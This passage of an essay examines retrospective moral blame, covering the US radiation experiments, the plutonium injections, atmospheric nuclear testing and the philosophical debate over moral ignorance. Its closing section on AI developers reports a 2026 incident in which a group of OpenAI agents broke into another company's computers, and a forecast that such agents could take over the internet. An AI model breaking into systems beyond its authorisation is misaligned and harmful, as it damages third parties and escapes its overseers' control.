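The Committee judged the experiments by basic ethical principles, by the policies of government agencies at the time, and by the rules of professional ethics that doctors and scientists widely accepted at the time. The American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996), which reprints the main passages, lists six basic principles:

- Do not treat people as mere means to the ends of others.
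- Do not deceive others.
- Do not inflict harm or risk of harm.
- Promote welfare and prevent harm.
- Treat people fairly and with equal respect.
- Respect the self-determination of others.

The Committee thought that all morally serious people accept these principles, but that each has exceptions. For example, a health officer who quarantines an infectious traveller overrides the traveller's self-determination to protect other people. The Committee did not rank the principles, because their relative importance depends on the circumstances.

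The Committee held that the six principles apply to the past because people do not usually think they are valid only at certain times, and commonly judge people in the past by them. This argument is weak on its own, since a common way of judging the past may be mistaken. It is stronger for principles as general as these. A doctor accused in 1945 of deceiving a patient is unlikely to have replied that deceit was acceptable at the time. He would more likely have said that keeping quiet about an injection was not deceit, or that the patient was better off not knowing. He and the Committee would then disagree about what the principle requires, and opinion about that can change even if the principle does not.

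The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reasoned that government policies create obligations because an agency that adopts a policy in effect promises to make reasonable efforts to follow it. Someone who chooses to work for an agency with a legitimate purpose takes on the duties of the job, including helping to keep that promise. But the Committee explained in a footnote to its findings that it would not blame an official for failing to carry out a morally unsound requirement, because basic principles take priority over the duties of a role.

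Professional rules work much like policies. Society lets a profession govern itself, and in return the profession commits to protecting the people it serves. The Committee thought a profession that fails to regulate itself may deserve collective blame.

Judging people by the policies and professional rules of their own time avoids the problem of retrospective judgement, but those standards don't cover conduct for which nobody had made a rule. Condemning a practice that every agency and profession allowed requires a basic principle.

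### What the rules of the time required

Much therefore depended on whether anyone in the 1940s and 1950s had required *informed consent*, the agreement of a person who understands what researchers intend to do. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments traced one such requirement to the creation of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb project in 1947. According to the Advisory Committee's *Minutes of January 19-20, 1995*, its staff relied on letters that the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that year. The staff argued that other agencies should be held to the same requirements, because the commission sponsored most radiation research, advised other agencies and supplied members for their committees. The Advisory Committee's members agreed, and also discussed how the commission's panel on radioisotopes had modified the requirements when applying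 them.

In August 1947 three American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of crimes against humanity for their experiments on prisoners. The judges cited ten principles for permissible research, now known as the Nuremberg Code, the most important of which was the subject's voluntary consent (Baker, 2017). They claimed that the ten rested on fundamental principles on which civilised societies "all agree". They needed a claim like this because the Code did not exist when the defendants acted. The Committee later defended its own basic principles in much the same way.

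Defense Secretary Charles E. Wilson made the Nuremberg Code his department's policy in the *Wilson Memorandum* of 26 February 1953. Susan Lederer, a historian of medicine on the Committee, found guidance from 1954 in the Yale University archives which suggested that the department also used the memorandum for research unrelated to atomic, biological or chemical warfare.

Doctors' practice differed from the written standards. The staff interviewed researchers and medical administrators from the post-war years, and most of the researchers seemed to have known of the Nuremberg Code but not thought it relevant to American research. One of the interviewers said that few institutions had any means of carrying out the standards that policymakers had written. Mark Goodman, writing for the American Physical Society, likewise concludes that researchers did not widely observe the Code's principles until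 decades later. Lederer has said the standards of the 1940s were "a lot murkier" than today's. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Human experiments* quotes her as doubting that the matter was so clear in 1946.

But researchers did know how to ask for consent. Healthy volunteers seem to have received fuller explanations than patients did, especially in research on infectious diseases. During the Second World War, a government research committee required prisoners in experiments to volunteer and sign consent forms. Doctors often did not follow this practice with patients. One researcher defended himself by pointing out that doctors at the time were doing more and more to their ordinary patients without talking to them much either.

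These findings count against officials more than against doctors. An official who approved a consent rule but did nothing to enforce it could not claim that nobody had thought of consent, whereas a hospital doctor might never have seen the rule.

### Who is to blame for a wrong

The Committee judged acts separately from the people who committed them. Michael Yesley, a lawyer at the Los Alamos laboratory who reviewed its conclusions, quotes its view that when someone has done wrong, "it does not follow that anyone should be blamed" (*"Ethical Harm" and the Plutonium Injection Experiments*, Los Alamos Science, 1995).

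Chapter 4 describes several factors that can reduce blame. One is factual ignorance, such as not knowing that a dose was dangerous. Another is "culturally induced moral ignorance", a failure to see that something is wrong because one's culture hides it. In the Committee's view, this reduces blame only if the person could not reasonably have been expected to overcome it, and it does not make the act any less wrong. Blame may also be reduced if people worked out the details of a principle only later. Someone in 1945, for example, could accept self-determination without seeing that it required a full explanation before an injection. Finally, an organisation may divide its work so unclearly that nobody can tell whose duty it was to enforce a policy.

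The Committee found government officials and investigators blameworthy for having no policies and practices to protect people in research that could not benefit them. It found them less blameworthy where there was reason to expect a direct medical benefit and, according to Yesley, where they thought the risk was slight.

Yesley found this conclusion somewhat opaque, and it seems to conflict with the excuse of moral ignorance. If investigators did not see the need for consent because of the culture of the time, it is unclear why they are to blame for not creating rules about it. The finding makes more sense for senior officials, who had considered consent and had the power to require it.

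### The plutonium injections

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working with the bomb project and its successor injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. They measured how much came out in the patients' urine and faeces, and used the results to estimate how much plutonium weapons workers had absorbed, based on how much the workers excreted. Newspaper articles identified five of the patients in 1993, and the public outcry led to the Committee's appointment.

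Many people compared the injections with the Nazi experiments. Yesley thought the comparison was misleading, because the doses were tiny and the patients, unlike prisoners in a concentration camp, could have refused if anyone had asked them. The Committee found no evidence that plutonium had injured any of the patients, and agreed that nuclear workers still benefit from the results.

The injections could have been risky even though no injury was evident. The researchers had expected the patients to die soon of their existing illnesses, but some lived for decades. Albert Stevens's doctors thought he had stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and survived for another twenty years. The Committee concluded in its final report (Department of Energy online edition) that Stevens and another patient, Elmer Allen, had lived long enough to be at risk of cancer from the plutonium. Choosing patients who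 were expected to die soon was some precaution, but it relied on diagnoses that could be wrong. It also suggests that the researchers were not certain the injections were harmless.

Eleven of the eighteen were patients in Rochester, New York. The Committee found that, on all the available evidence, none of them knew about or agreed to being used in an experiment that could not help them. Documents from follow-up studies in the early 1950s suggest that the researchers meant to keep this from them. Somebody may have told Allen that his injection was experimental, but probably nobody told him that it offered him no benefit.

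The Committee judged the injections wrong because the researchers had deceived the patients and used them as mere means. The low risk did not change this, nor did the value of the research, because the researchers could have achieved the same goals by asking the patients. Yesley thinks that most of the patients, or others in their place, would have agreed if someone had explained that the risk was small and the work would protect people engaged in national defence. That makes the failure to ask harder to excuse, since asking would have hindered the project very little. The existence of plutonium was a secret when the injections began, but without naming it, a doctor could still have told patients that the injection was a test and would not help them.

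The Committee did not severely censure the researchers as individuals. It found that doctors in the 1940s commonly used patients as research subjects without telling them, and all eighteen injections came before the Nuremberg judgment. Yesley adds that no regulation or professional standard then required the consent of hospital patients. This is a good defence for most of the injections but a doubtful one for Allen's in July 1947, since Carroll Wilson wrote his first letter on consent that April.

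The concealment also weakens the excuse that the researchers did not know their actions were wrong. People who hide what they have done often suspect that others would object, although researchers might also have wanted to keep a military secret or to spare patients worry. In 1950 Joseph Hamilton, who had led the Californian part of the project, warned that proposed radiation experiments on healthy people would have "a little of the Buchenwald touch". His warning came three years after the last plutonium injection, so it does not show what he thought while the injections were under way.

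The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments did not make remedies depend on blame. It held that people used in research without their consent "were wronged even if they were not harmed", but it generally recommended only an apology where there was no material harm. Yesley remarked that this restored the legal requirement of harm that the Committee had set aside in its moral judgement. The Committee recommended that the families of the plutonium patients also receive money, because officials had kept the facts from them to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, which denied them the chance to pursue a grievance. It noted that Congress might have to pass a law to pay them.

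### National security and deliberate releases

The researchers' strongest excuse was that the country needed the bomb and the workers who made it needed protection. The Committee accepted that aim as laudable but held that only extraordinary circumstances could justify officials and doctors in deceiving research subjects. Its staff director, Dan Guttman, pointed out that Charles Wilson had adopted the Nuremberg Code, which required consent, during the Korean War. Wilson presumably did not believe that war suspended the need for consent. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who advised the Committee, argued that national security could not override some obligations to human beings.

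The government's record in the 1940s was inconsistent, however. Lederer and Jay Katz, another member, contrasted the wartime consent forms for prisoners with the American decision at about the same time not to prosecute Japanese scientists who had experimented with chemical and biological weapons. A doctor who looked to his government for moral guidance could have found support for either attitude toward research subjects.

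The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments did not apply the requirement of individual consent to deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. It explained in a note to chapter 4 that risk, benefit and national security also have different implications for such releases, which it covered separately in chapter 11. The best known is the Green Run of December 1949, in which the Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force released radioactive gases from the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State to study how the gases spread and whether instruments could detect them. A doctor can accept one patient's refusal and ask another, but if every household downwind had to consent to a release, one refusal would stop it. The same rule would let a single household block a factory's emissions.

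In place of consent, the Committee asked whether officials had weighed the risks against the purpose, how much they had told the public, and what they had disclosed afterwards. Here too it had evidence that people at the time had considered these questions, so it was not judging them by a standard invented later. In an April 1995 draft of the chapter on deliberate releases, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (1995) noted that those who proposed the releases often, though not always, weighed the risks and debated what the public should know.

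Clinton's charter had listed thirteen releases, and the Committee found several hundred. Most were done to test weapons, the safety of equipment or how radiation disperses, not to study its effects on people. Where scientists had later reconstructed the doses, the Committee thought the radiation alone was unlikely to have directly harmed members of the public. It was more critical of the secrecy, which had lasted for decades despite repeated requests for information. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1995) quotes the Committee's conclusion that physical harm was "probably less than the damage" done by secrecy and later dishonesty.

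This part of the inquiry is closest to Archer and Boyd. The hundred settlers could not each have been given a veto over a national weapons programme, but they could expect the directors to weigh the danger to them honestly and to tell them about it once secrecy was no longer necessary. Either director could meet or fail these standards regardless of the wind direction. The Committee also found that events raising the same concerns could take place in secret under the environmental laws of 1995, because secrecy could be used to avoid the required public review.

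The uranium miners, by contrast, suffered severe harm from a known danger. The government studied the miners while they dug uranium for its weapons, and knew they were breathing radon, a radioactive gas, at well above hazardous levels. It did not require anyone to ventilate the mines and did not adequately warn the men. At least several hundred died of lung cancer. The knowledge and moral standards of the time are enough to condemn this, but the Committee's summary of its findings blames "the government" and does not name any official.

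### Naming the culprits

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments was divided throughout its existence over whether to name individuals, as Buchanan wrote in *The Controversy over Retrospective Moral Judgment* (1996). Faden had hoped to settle the question in January 1995. In the transcript of that month's meeting, *Public Meeting* (1995), she asks the members to agree on who could be held culpable, for what, and by what criteria, so that they could move on to remedies the next month.

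Buchanan argued for judging individuals. He thought people in authority had been responsible for enforcing the policies they announced, and that a general verdict on institutions would let them escape censure. He also wanted to rule out the defence that someone else in the chain of command should have dealt with the matter. In *Judging the Past* (1996), he held that whether we can legitimately judge past practices affects how we should view and judge institutions now. According to Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation* course notes, he also thought such judgements could deter future wrongdoing.

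Few of the members who urged restraint argued that the past could not be judged. Ruth Macklin, a philosopher on the Committee, summed up the discussion by saying that members agreed retrospective moral judgements were possible but worried that poor evidence might lead them to blame the wrong people. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, thought publishing all the facts might matter more than blaming individuals. Henry Royal, a specialist in nuclear medicine, warned that a missing document proves little after forty years. He also suggested that officials might have been improving their ethical policies slowly and unevenly. Duncan Thomas, a biostatistician, compared the Committee to a grand jury, which decides only whether there is a case to answer. Philip Russell, a physician, replied that the public might treat the Committee's verdict as final, so that anyone it named would in effect be convicted without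 a trial.

The members tested their ideas on experiments with total-body irradiation, in which doctors exposed cancer patients' whole bodies to radiation. Eugene Saenger ran a military-funded programme of this kind in Cincinnati that lasted until 1971. Some reviewers had objected to it at the time. Saenger told the staff that he had disagreed with the argument that such treatment offered no hope against solid tumours, and that he had not received the military's earlier summaries of the research. Eli Glatstein, a radiation oncologist, suspected that experiments like these would have ended much sooner without the military's money.

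Several of the Committee's mitigating factors might apply to Saenger. He lacked some relevant facts, he may have sincerely expected his patients to benefit, and no single agency was in charge. But he had read the published articles, and some of his contemporaries had seen the problem. Russell thought the case combined bad science, bad administration and inadequate oversight, and that it was almost impossible to determine where the critical blame lay.

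The philosopher Tom Beauchamp thought the Committee had been too timid. In *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors* (1996), he agreed that we can sometimes hold people and institutions responsible for what they did more than half a century earlier, but argued that the final report did not altogether follow its own framework. The Committee had concentrated on wrongdoing and discussed conditions that excuse people, without thoroughly assessing who was culpable or who was excused. He was much harder on the University of California at San Francisco, where doctors had injected three of the eighteen plutonium patients, because its own committee of inquiry reached no significant judgement even about wrongdoing.

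Beauchamp's criticism is fair for the plutonium injections, since historians know the names of several of the scientists and can read some of what they wrote about withholding information from patients. The Committee could have asked whether each scientist knew of Carroll Wilson's letters and whether he took part in the concealment. It would probably have excused some and blamed others. But the members who urged restraint were right that nobody could reliably judge individual scientists for most of the 4,000 experiments, because the records are fragmentary.

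But the government caused some of the gaps in the evidence. The Committee found that officials who kept programmes secret for legitimate reasons often failed to create or keep adequate records. If missing records always count in an official's favour, officials who keep poor records are safer from blame than those who document their decisions. The Committee avoided some of this unfairness by treating secrecy and poor record-keeping as wrongs in themselves, because it could establish these wrongs without knowing what each official had thought.

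## Are people excused for sharing the moral errors of their time?

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments allowed moral ignorance to reduce blame if a person's culture had caused it and he could not reasonably have overcome it. It is hard to tell who could have overcome it, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Judging people against their contemporaries is an old problem. Arpaly, in *Widespread Wrongdoing*, recalls the long dispute over whether Noah, whom Genesis describes as "blameless among his contemporaries", was a righteous man or only better than the people around him. By contrast, most of the officials who ran nuclear tests were probably no worse than the people around them, and their defenders offer this as an excuse.

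### Is the past too distant to judge?

Bernard Williams thought that moral judgement does not apply to some past societies. He called this view the *relativism of distance*. According to the lecture *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), he first argued for it in 1974 and never changed his mind.

Williams called a conflict between two moral outlooks a *real* confrontation if a group with one outlook could adopt the other and live by it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves. Otherwise it is *notional*. He thought words such as "right" and "wrong" have a point only where the other outlook bears on our own concerns, which it doesn't in a notional confrontation. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so on his view we should not appraise their outlooks. He made an exception for justice, partly because we can call a whole society unjust without asking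 whether anyone was to blame.

Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, objects that this condition rules out judging far more outlooks than Williams wanted. No group could now sincerely live as the Victorians did, denying women the vote and hiding women's ankles out of shame, yet Williams did not put the Victorians beyond judgement. She also asks why our ability to adopt an outlook should determine whether we may judge it. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by interpreting his idea of an outlook differently.

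Even if that defence succeeds, it does not apply to the nuclear testers. Several governments still keep nuclear weapons for reasons that the planners of Castle Bravo would have recognised, so people can live by the planners' outlook today.

### Blame and disappointment

Fricker suspects that Williams was really uneasy about *blame*, and she keeps that part of his view. She argues that we can blame someone only if we could reasonably have expected him to act differently. Some people cannot form the moral thought that would have led them to act differently, because it is not yet part of the ordinary moral thinking of their time and place. We should not blame them for wrong acts that result from this inability.

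Her example is a schoolmaster from a few decades ago who caned boys, without sadism or self-deception, because nearly everyone thought it a proper part of discipline. She judges that he assaulted children and that this was bad, but she doesn't blame him. A colleague who saw how brutal caning was and did it anyway would be blameworthy, since "exceptional moral insight places an exceptional moral burden". This argument doesn't excuse Henry VIII, because it was routine in Tudor England to think that a man should not kill his wife.

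Fricker also considers a schoolmaster who still canes pupils a few years later, when critics are beginning to persuade people. She thinks he deserves *moral-epistemic disappointment*, a personal criticism, short of blame, for failing to imagine what others were starting to see.

The weak point of Fricker's account is the line between ignorance that comes from a person's culture and ignorance that comes from his own history. She would blame a present-day schoolmaster who thinks caning is normal because he was beaten as a child, but not an earlier one who thought it normal because his society did, although neither chose his upbringing. Fricker accepts that this leaves room for moral luck and that the line is vague. She does not decide which side of it a boy raised among violent gangs falls on. She also does not say how many pupils would have had to protest before the case against caning counted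 as available to their teacher.

### Does moral ignorance work like factual ignorance?

Gideon Rosen, a philosopher at Princeton, excuses many more people than Fricker does. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker who trespasses because he has missed the signs. If he watched for them with ordinary care, he is not to blame for his ignorance and so not to blame for trespassing. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends applying the same principle to people who know the facts but not that their act is wrong. The fullest version of the argument, which Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, sets out in order to criticise it, runs roughly as follows:

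1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
2. He is to blame for being ignorant only if he neglected a duty to inquire, for example by not asking questions or not stopping to think.
3. He neglected that duty either knowingly or out of ignorance, and if it was out of ignorance, the first two steps apply again.
4. All blame must therefore go back to something he did while knowing that he should not.

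Rosen's main example is a slave-owner in ancient Sumer. As Rosen describes it, nobody there had ever objected to slavery on principle, so the owner would have needed to be a moral genius to see that it was wrong. Rosen also considers an American father in 1952 who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters. His third example is President Truman, supposing that bombing Hiroshima was wrong but that Truman ordered it after scrupulously reviewing the arguments on both sides. Rosen blames none of them. He would judge the slave-owner differently if the case against slavery had been "staring him in the face" and he had refused to look.

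Elizabeth Harman disputes the first step. If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee believing that it is sugar, and has no reason to suspect otherwise, she is blameless. But if Alice thinks a powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and puts it in Bob's coffee, she is to blame, even though she does not know that it is cyanide either. Ignorance alone therefore does not excuse, though a firm false belief might. Rosen later accepted this about cases like Alice's. Harman argues that the same is true of moral doubt, so someone who acts while unsure whether the act is wrong may be blameworthy, unless he had no option that he was sure was permissible.

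Her deeper objection concerns people who have no doubts. Anne is blameless because she did not know the facts that made her act wrong, but the slave-owner knows that he is enslaving people, which is what makes his act wrong. Harman thinks this knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy. She holds that we have a moral duty to believe the moral truths relevant to what we do, and suggests that people often fail in this duty because they care too little about what matters, such as other people's suffering.

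On Harman's view, a man might reflect honestly, listen to his critics, reach the wrong conclusion and still be to blame. She usually denies that such a man's belief is justified, but if it is, she accepts that he is blameworthy anyway and calls him morally unlucky. Anyone who thinks blame depends on control will find this hard to accept. Harman says she has set out an alternative to Rosen's view rather than proved it. Its main support is that it seems implausible to excuse, for instance, a gangster who sincerely believes in killing for his family.

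### Choosing not to know

Rosen and Fricker both assume that a society can prevent its members from recognising a moral truth. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams denied this in 1994. She argued that anyone who can negate a sentence can imagine her society organised differently, so no culture makes people unable to question its practices. People who profit from a practice also have a motive not to question it. She therefore thought that much of what looks like cultural blindness is *affected ignorance*, a choice not to know what one can and should know. One of her examples is a torturer who calls his method "the parrot's swing" and so avoids thinking about what it does to people.

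The best reply comes from Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*. Aristotle benefited from slavery and had reason not to examine it, but he did examine it, and concluded that some slavery was natural. His failure to see that slavery was wrong looks more like inability than refusal. Benson also considers a slave who was born into the system and half accepts it. We can hardly accuse him of protecting a privilege. Benson adds that whether someone is able to work out a moral truth matters less than whether it is fair to demand it of him, and it may be unfair if his position makes it very hard.

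Moody-Adams's argument can survive in a narrower form. Freedman, in *Knowing Better*, thinks that many people who benefit from their ignorance never chose it, but are still culpable if the facts were easy enough to know, because their gain harms others. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) traces much moral ignorance to vice, which can make the ignorance culpable however widespread it is. On this account, an official who dismisses critics out of arrogance could be to blame without having decided to avoid the truth.

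### Three questions for the record

People who blame past wrongdoers usually argue, as Levy (2024), in *Does moral ignorance excuse?*, puts it, that they were not really ignorant or that their ignorance was itself culpable. A historian can look for evidence of either by asking:

- Did people at the time raise the objection?
- Did the risk-takers hear it?
- Did they gain from ignoring it?

Defenders of several of these theories can use the answers. For Fricker, objections made at the time show how available a moral idea had become. For Rosen, a person who has heard a serious objection has a reason to inquire, and if he does not, he may be to blame for remaining ignorant. An objection may also leave him unsure, which puts him in Alice's position. Moody-Adams and Freedman would pay most attention to what he gained. Harman doesn't need any of the answers to find someone blameworthy, but a person's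 response to an objection is evidence of how much he cared about the people it concerned.

Three positive answers do not prove guilt, because a person can hear an objection, weigh it honestly and reject it, perhaps rightly. He may also be at fault when all three answers are negative, since the people with most reason to object may have had no way of making themselves heard. Most of what we know about opinion in ancient Sumer, for example, comes from people who were not slaves.

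### Objections to atmospheric testing

Nuclear weapons testing raised two moral questions that are easy to confuse. One was whether a government may endanger people living near a test site without moving or warning them. The other was whether it may add a little radiation to everyone's food and air, including in countries that had no part in the Cold War.

The planners of Castle Bravo knew it was wrong to endanger inhabited islands, since their own rules forbade any shot that would do so. Their mistake about the bomb's cloud was factual.

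Public objection to the tests grew quickly after Bravo, largely because the contaminated Japanese fishing boat reached port in mid-March 1954 and newspapers reported the crew's illness. On 2 April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called in parliament for a "standstill" in testing until the powers could agree on a ban. On 20 April a group of Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to have the tests in their islands stopped or, if the tests were absolutely necessary, to have people and their belongings moved to a safe distance first. In Japan a petition against hydrogen bombs, begun in a Tokyo suburb that spring, had more than 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955.

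General Clarkson and Alvin Graves fired Bravo on 1 March, before Nehru's objection and the islanders' petition, so they had not ignored either. The officials who approved the next Pacific test series, in 1956, did not have that excuse, because the UN body that supervised American rule in the islands had debated the petition in July 1954.

The case against worldwide fallout took longer to develop. In June 1956 geneticists advising the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that any dose of radiation to the reproductive organs could cause harmful mutations, although they thought people received much less radiation from fallout than from medical X-rays. In an appeal broadcast from Oslo on 23 April 1957, Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel peace laureate, warned that radioactive material from nuclear tests was entering food and bones and would harm later generations. In January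 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop testing.

The most precise objection came from Andrei Sakharov, one of the makers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1958 he published an estimate that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. Much of the estimated toll came from carbon-14, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike nitrogen in the air and stays radioactive for thousands of years. He put the tests so far at about 50 megatons, which implied 500,000 deaths. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, which was disputed then and is still hard to test directly. The article also suited the Soviet government, which had just announced a halt to its own tests, but neither point shows that the estimate was wrong.

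### What the testers answered

The testers heard these objections and replied to them. Two days after Schweitzer's broadcast, Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in an open letter to him that each person's risk from fallout was very small, much smaller than other risks people accept for comfort and progress. He said it was worth bearing because the free world could not otherwise defend itself. Edward Teller argued in print and in a televised debate with Pauling in 1958 that more tests would lead to weapons with less fallout, and that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban.

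Libby and Sakharov could both have been right about the numbers, because Libby was describing the risk to one person and Sakharov was counting total deaths. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next 8,000 years and each lives for 70 years, over a trillion people will live in that period. If fallout kills 500,000 of them, each has had less than one chance in two million of being a victim. Libby and Sakharov's disagreement was partly moral, about whether a great many tiny risks add up to a grave wrong. Sakharov also stressed that later generations could not defend themselves and that nobody could ever prove which deaths the tests had caused.

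Deterrence was a serious argument for testing nuclear weapons despite the deaths from fallout. If tests made a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people even half a percentage point less likely, they would save 500,000 lives on average, as many as Sakharov thought they would kill. Officials who had lived through the Second World War and then seen the Soviet Union test a fusion device in 1953 could sincerely believe this argument. Their own families were exposed to the same fallout in air and milk as everyone else's.

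But the deterrence argument justifies a test only if that test made war less likely, and the twentieth large bomb presumably added less deterrence than the first, though nobody could measure the effect of either. The testers were also weighing their own country's security against harm to people in India or Japan, and to people not yet born, who had never agreed to this. Nehru objected partly on these grounds, so repeating that the tests protected the free world did not answer him.

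Whether the testers gained from ignoring their critics has a mixed answer. They gained no more money from dismissing Schweitzer than from agreeing with him. The Atomic Energy Commission, however, both built the weapons and told the public how dangerous the fallout was, so an honest admission of danger would have threatened its main work. In 1955 it kept the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, from giving a paper on radiation and heredity at a UN conference in Geneva. That looks much more like affected ignorance than Libby's letter does. (The commission's scientists also measured strontium-90 in bones in "sunshine units", a term Moody-Adams could have put beside the parrot's swing, though it came from the code name of the project.)

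President Eisenhower is closer to Rosen's Truman. He defended testing during the 1956 election campaign, when his opponent Adlai Stevenson proposed stopping the largest tests, but he kept considering a ban and suspended American tests from the end of October 1958. On Rosen's view, he may be blameless even if the earlier tests were wrong. On Fricker's view, he was at worst a slow learner during a period of change, so disappointment in him is appropriate. Harman would ask how much weight he gave to the people downwind, and having thought hard about testing would not by itself excuse him.

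Sakharov's record is harder for Fricker to explain than for Harman. In 1961 he wrote to Khrushchev against resuming tests, was publicly rebuked, and then helped design the largest bomb ever exploded, which yielded about 50 megatons when it was tested that October. It was built to produce little fallout for its size, but he estimated that its carbon-14 alone would kill hundreds of thousands of people. He thought at the time that a balance of power made the world safer. If people with exceptional insight bear a greater burden, he may have been more to blame than colleagues who never bothered to do the calculation. Fricker can soften this conclusion by pointing to the pressure he was under. Harman can say more simply that Sakharov's colleagues cared less, which seems to better explain why most people admire him more.

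In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Anyone who tested there afterwards was going against what had become a common standard. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither had signed the treaty, so they broke no promise, but their officials could not have claimed to be unaware of the objection.

### Excuses, wrongs and secrecy

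None of these excuses makes an act right. Fricker still calls the caning an assault, and Rosen still calls the father's treatment of his daughters unfair. Rosen adds that when the daughters reproach their father, he should apologise and make amends if he can, even though he has a good defence against blame. If Bravo's planners turned out to be blameless, the people of Rongelap would have the same claim to an apology and compensation. Rosen also says that the victims of a blameless wrong are obliged to forgive the person who did it. That may be too much to ask of the islanders, and it would apply only to the planners, not to what the government owes.

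An excuse based on ignorance also lasts only as long as the ignorance. An official who approved a test in 1953, when few people had thought about worldwide fallout, could not use the same excuse for approving another in 1958. By then the objection had been raised, and he would have had to answer it.

Secrecy makes it harder to interpret a lack of objections. The Marshall Islanders petitioned after the Bravo hydrogen bomb test because they had not known enough to petition before it. When testers hide the danger from the people at risk, the absence of protest is not evidence that people at the time could not have seen the testing as wrong, and the testers have caused the silence that they or their defenders later cite. A historian should then ask what those people would have said if they had known, and the petition of April 1954 is good evidence of that.

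Some secrecy had a legitimate purpose. Bravo's fallout revealed something of the bomb's design, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out much of it from Japanese analyses of the ash. But the Atomic Energy Commission waited until February 1955, almost a year after the test, to tell the public that fallout had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. It could have described the danger without describing the device. The planners could also have offered the islanders a ship without revealing the design.

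As with the plutonium injections, concealment can undermine a plea of moral ignorance. In the mid-1950s the commission's scientists collected bones, many of them from dead children, to measure strontium-90 from fallout, and gave some of the doctors who supplied the bones a false account of their purpose. Critics of testing would have wanted this research done, and the results helped to show how far fallout had spread. But whoever devised the false account can hardly claim not to have realised that people might object.

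## What record of foresight are AI developers leaving?

Historians had to wait decades to read the midnight weather briefing for Castle Bravo, but companies that build advanced AI publish safety policies, accounts of accidents and essays by their chief executives while they work. The fullest records for 2025 and 2026 come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models. Nearly all of it comes from people with a product to sell or a decision to defend. But the documents have dates on them, which limits what these people can later claim not to have known.

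### Beliefs about catastrophe

In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the probability of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at between 10% and 25%, whether through AI itself, through misuse or because society could not cope. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes this range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a stronger claim than his. In early 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, put the probability of annihilation at about 20%.

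The one-in-a-hundred risk in Archer's file applied to a single test, whereas these figures cover a whole industry, have no clear end date and rest on no published calculation. To judge Anthropic, someone would also need to know how much the company's own work changes the risk. If the risk is 15% with Anthropic and would be 16% without it, the company has made people safer. If those figures are reversed, it has added one percentage point of risk, which is 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Amodei believes that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk, but he does not say by how much.

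In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers who make the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing it was possible to build AI safely, "we would stop". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for what it is racing to build. People who judge Amodei later will therefore find that he knew of the objection that careful work might not be enough, and will have to ask what evidence he had against it.

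The warnings became more specific during 2026. In January Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Senior executives also signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that placed the need "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab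 Employee Open Letter*).

Less than seven weeks later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time had come, and gave two reasons. One was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was a July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's computers. He warned that in 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

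That forecast will be useful to later judges because it gives a date range, March to September 2027. But an uneventful 2027 would not prove it wrong, because Amodei described what such agents could do, and companies have since taken precautions. He also wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Like Bethe's recollection of the ignition calculation, this is a later account of an earlier opinion, and anyone relying on it should compare it with what Amodei said in 2023.

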